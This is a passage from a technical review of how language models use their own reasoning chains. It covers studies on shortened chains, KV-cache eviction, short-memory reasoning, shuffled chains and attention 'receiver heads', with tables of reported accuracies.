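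With stepwise internalization, training can stop before the whole chain is gone, as a compromise between speed and accuracy. On 11-digit multiplication, a GPT-2 Small that still wrote part of its chain got over 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as with the full chain.

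## Which earlier tokens can be deleted without losing the answer?

Deng and colleagues retrained their models each time they removed part of the chain. Other researchers delete tokens while a model is still reasoning, mostly to save memory. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) puts a typical chain on a competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the key-value cache of Qwen3-8B at 4.8 GB after 32,000 tokens. In some experiments, researchers deleted 90% of the cache without any loss of accuracy, which suggests that the model rarely rereads most of what it wrote. Whether this conclusion holds depends on how and when the researchers delete the tokens.

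Suppose a model has written "Marcus is 26 − 5 = 21. Leo is 2 × 21 = 42." Researchers can take away the first 21 in four ways:

| Method | What happens to the first 21 | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Train on shortened text | The training chains leave it out | Weights that have adjusted to the gap |
| Delete text and run the model again | The network processes the shortened text from the start | Only what the remaining text contains |
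| Drop cached keys and values | Tokens written from then on can't attend to it | Whatever tokens in between took from it |
| Block attention | No later token can attend to it | The later text, which the model wrote with access to it |

If researchers drop the first "21" from the cache after the model has written "42", the cached vectors at the second "21" don't change, and they keep anything that attention heads copied there from the first. The model may well have read the first "21" even if it no longer needs it. If researchers instead delete the first "21" from the text and rerun the model, it recomputes the later vectors, so the value can come only from the remaining text.

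### Training on shortened chains

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, had models write chains, kept those that led to the right answer and deleted the least important words. They took the importance scores from LLMLingua-2, a small separate model that predicts which words GPT-4 would label important. Equations scored high, and connecting words such as "so" and "since" scored low. One shortened step reads "Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42". They then fine-tuned each model on its own shortened chains, with a number after the question that set the share to keep. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

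| Share of the chain to keep | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full chain | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 86.1% | 47.8% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 40.2% |

Larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B shortened its GSM8K reasoning chains from 313 to 181 tokens and lost less than 0.4 percentage points. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, Xia and colleagues also lowered the length limit in proportion to the share of tokens kept, so part of the loss there may come from chains that hit the limit.

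Like Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which removed words such as "digit" and "carry", this shows that a model can learn to get from one equation to the next without the words in between. It doesn't show that the original model ignored those words, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the importance scores came from a different model, not from the tested model's attention.

Some of the deleted words may also have been useful in ways that the scores didn't measure. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) gives examples in which TokenSkip removed words that the model needed to finish its reasoning, and suggests that models trained on the shortened reasoning lose the ability to end it properly.

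Deleting whole steps does more damage. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained models on chains with some steps missing. As the share of missing steps grew, accuracy fell steadily to that of the untrained base model. Changing the content within steps lowered accuracy far less. A model can apparently learn to fill in the words between two equations, but it learns little from a chain whose steps no longer follow from each other.

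### Dropping entries from the cache

Dropping cached keys and values requires no training and leaves the text as it is. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *R-KV*, tested this on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. After every 128 new tokens, they cut the cache back to a fixed size. They always kept the last eight tokens and scored the others by how much attention those eight paid them, with a penalty for tokens whose keys resembled many other keys. The table shows the cache size at which each model still matched its accuracy with the full cache:

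| Model | Problems | Average chain | Cache needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 2,979 tokens | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 15,536 tokens | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 2,833 tokens | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 12,402 tokens | 25% |

The percentages exaggerate the difference between the two problem sets. The Llama model needed 1,024 cached tokens on MATH-500 and 1,536 on AIME 2024, only 50% more, although its reasoning chains were five times as long on AIME.

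The penalty matters because these models repeat themselves. On one easy problem, the model worked out that 3 students leave early, then rechecked the problem 13 times and reached the same conclusion each time. SnapKV, an earlier method that ranks tokens by attention alone, kept many of these repetitions. Cai and colleagues explain that repeated passages attract attention from their own copies, as one would expect if induction heads search for earlier occurrences of the current text. A token can therefore receive high attention even when the model could easily do without it.

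The model also used more of the chain than the 10% figure suggests. Every token stayed in the cache until the next cut, so tokens generated before that cut could use information from it. Each attention head also had its own budget and could keep different tokens, so ten heads that each kept a different tenth of the chain would together keep all of it.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Think Clearly* that dropping a few tokens could raise accuracy. Every 200 tokens, they inserted an instruction to stop and summarise, and measured which earlier steps the end-of-reasoning marker attended to. They dropped tokens from the steps that got the least attention, removed the instruction and let the model continue. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.9% to 63.4%, while the average cache shrank by only 3%.

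They attribute the gain to the removal of distracting text. The evidence for this is thin on the hardest problems, because each AIME set has only 30 of them:

| Tokens dropped | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| At random | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Least attention so far | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| From the least-attended steps | 46.7% | 36.7% |

Their method solved three more problems than the full cache in 2024 and four more in 2025. Random dropping solved as many as the full cache in one year and three more in the other, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

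A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 42.6% with the full cache to 40.2% with half of it and 36.0% with a quarter. StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the latest ones instead of choosing among the older ones, scored 39.4% and 35.4% at those sizes. Every method in the comparison also kept the whole problem statement. The problem and the most recent steps therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and choosing among the older tokens added little.

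StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens because many attention heads put much of their weight there, regardless of the tokens' content. These heads attend to the first token when nothing in the text is relevant. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, deleting that token makes the softmax multiply all the other weights by ten, and the head adds ten times as much of everything else to the residual stream. The output may then change a lot even though the model never used the token's content, so a harmful deletion doesn't prove rereading either.

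Work from 2026 has concentrated on what goes wrong under tight memory budgets. *What Matters for Aggressive Decoding-Time KV Eviction?* (2026) points out that the model can't recover a deleted token, and describes two kinds of mistake. Noisy attention scores can cause a useful token to fall just below the cut-off and be deleted, while averaging the scores over too long a period keeps tokens that no longer matter. *RoCoKV* (2026) adjusts its deletions to how uncertain the model is about its next tokens and, like R-KV, gives repetitive tokens lower scores.

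*Spend Bytes on Breadth* compares keeping a few older tokens at full precision with using the same amount of memory to keep more of them at 2 to 4 bits per number. In two of its three models, dropping tokens failed mostly because the model went off course and never reached a conclusion. Keeping more tokens at low precision, down to about 2 bits, made this less common. These models seem to need rough access to many earlier tokens more than exact access to a few, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they never go back to most of the chain.

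### Reasoning with a short memory

After a token's cache entry is dropped, the vectors of later tokens still hold information from it. Clearing the whole context and starting again from a short piece of text can remove that information too. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains models to reason this way. The model writes a chunk of, for example, 8,000 tokens. The training program then has it continue from a fresh prompt that contains only a short carryover from that chunk, such as its last few tokens.

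The model loses any result that isn't in the prompt or the carryover, both as text and as cached activations. It therefore has to write down whatever it will need later, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so successfully. The method implements the view Levy and colleagues proposed, in which only the text persists. Hou and colleagues' addition network had a similar limit, with access to only the last few lines of its scratchpad.

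*AbridgeKV* (2026) compresses each block of 512 reasoning tokens into the cached keys and values of a few learned pause tokens. These keys and values can hold partial results that the text never stated, so the method is closer to Coconut's latent vectors than to a written summary. *AbridgeKV* also lists several methods that train models to summarise their own reasoning in text, including InftyThink and Accordion-Thinking.

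In all these cases, training teaches the model to prepare for losing earlier tokens. These cases show that a short state can be enough to continue a long chain of reasoning, but not that ordinary models keep one. An ordinary model can normally attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to gather its results before the end of a chunk.

### Shuffled and stripped chains

Deleting text from a finished chain and running the model again tests what the model needs in order to state the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, did this with three models of 32 to 671 billion parameters. They altered each model's own chains and had it answer at once, so that it couldn't solve the problem again. The problems came from AIME 2025, CodeElo (competitive programming) and GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives the accuracy of OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1,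 in that order:

| Change to the chain | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 91 / 89% | 56 / 50 / 63% | 58 / 71 / 79% |
| Lines shuffled | 78 / 91 / 90% | 46 / 43 / 61% | 56 / 71 / 79% |
| Words shuffled | 78 / 62 / 90% | 0 / 31 / 27% | 48 / 56 / 70% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1 / 3 / 16% | 13 / 27 / 21% | 27 / 44 / 56% |
| No chain | 0 / 4 / 0% | 8 / 22 / 0% | 36 / 44 / 47% |

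The abstract's claim that shuffling the lines of a reasoning chain lowers scores by less than 0.5 percentage points holds for mathematics but not for code, where the three models lost between 2.5 and 9.6 points. This is probably because the chains for code contain drafts of the program, and a program needs its lines in order.

One of the chains shows why mathematics suffers so little. Its answer is 70, and the model wrote "70" as its answer seven times, in seven different lines. However the lines are arranged, the answer is easy to find. Chen and colleagues then removed particular kinds of text from GPT-OSS's AIME chains:

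| Change to the prompt or chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| All letters masked | 96.0% |
| All letters deleted | 90.0% |
| Question deleted | 89.3% |
| Correct answer masked wherever it occurs | 73.3% |
| All letters and the correct answer deleted | 58.7% |
| All digits masked | 0.0% |

At least in mathematics, the digits were essential and the prose was not. But the last row was almost bound to be zero, because AIME answers are whole numbers, so masking the digits also hides the answer. With only the answer masked, which is a more informative test, GPT-OSS still got 73.3% right, probably by redoing the last step. In the chain above, it could recover the masked 70 by adding 21 and 49.

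Deleting the question also lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but the chain opens by restating the question, so the model could read it there. When Chen and colleagues deleted the question and also masked the letters and the answer, accuracy fell to 18.8%. Removing any one of these had little or moderate effect while the model could still use the others. Dalton found the same pattern with a carry that the model had written in two sentences.

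GPT-OSS doesn't simply pick the most frequent answer. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. Liu's smallest models were much easier to mislead, so model size may explain the difference.

Liu also shuffled the steps of GSM8K chains for these small models. They kept 68% to 87% of the benefit of having a chain. When Liu shuffled every step except the one with the answer and left that one at the end, Qwen and Llama recovered 99% and 93% of the loss. On two tasks without a numerical answer, much less of the benefit survived:

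| Share of the chain's benefit kept after shuffling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 44% | 21% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 45.5% | 6.8% |

According to Liu, this happens because these chains have no final number to copy. In the swapping task, the order of the steps probably also matters. The chain may record who holds which object after every swap, and once the records are out of order, the model can't identify which one is the latest.

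All these experiments start from a chain that the model wrote in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that models might one day write their steps in parallel, but acknowledge that they tested only the final answer. That can't work on a serial problem, where each step needs the result of the one before. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* found that training on shuffled chains made models worse at reasoning. *Text and Patterns* (2022) shuffled the words in a prompt's worked examples, which tests what a model learns from examples rather than how it uses its own chain.

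### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

While a model is still reasoning, some attention heads repeatedly attend to particular sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 reasoning chains, averaging 144 sentences each, that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for hard problems from MATH. For every head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from all sentences at least four sentences later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, put much of it on a few sentences.

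The same heads tended to concentrate their attention on particular sentences across different problems. Heads' scores on one half of the problems correlated with their scores on the other half at 0.67. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between them, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

These heads attended mostly to sentences that stated plans ("Let me compute each term"), expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that digits matter most, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested how a model reads off its answer at the end. Bogdan and colleagues left out the nearest sentences, where a model usually needs the result of a calculation.

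To see whether the heads matter, they switched off groups of them and compared the damage with that from other heads in the same layers:

| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

When Bogdan and colleagues switched off 128 heads, there was no significant effect, whether these were receiver heads or others. Receiver heads mattered more than the others only when they switched off more than a quarter of the network's heads, so no small set of receiver heads is indispensable. A sentence's position also affects its score, because early sentences compete with fewer others for attention and late ones are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out nearby sentences.

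They then blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token of the same chain. As a check, they had the model rewrite the chain 100 times from each sentence onwards, to see how later sentences changed when that sentence said something different. The two measures correlated weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart.

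One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first answers 20, because the number has five digits worth four bits each. It then converts the number to 419,430, which needs 19 bits, and points out the conflict. It repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again and concludes that leading zeros don't count. Blocking the sentence that first gave 419,430 markedly affected the sentence that began the recheck and the one that confirmed the result ("That seems correct"). Blocking the sentence that gave 19 bits markedly affected the question about why the two answers differ.

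Blocking attention changes predictions at particular later sentences, often far away. It doesn't show whether the final answer would have changed, because the later text was already fixed. It also puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

A model may no longer need tokens it has just reread. For example, the model used the sentence that first gave 419,430 to check its work, and by the end of the recheck it had written the number again. Deleting the original sentence from the cache at that point would probably have left the answer at 19.
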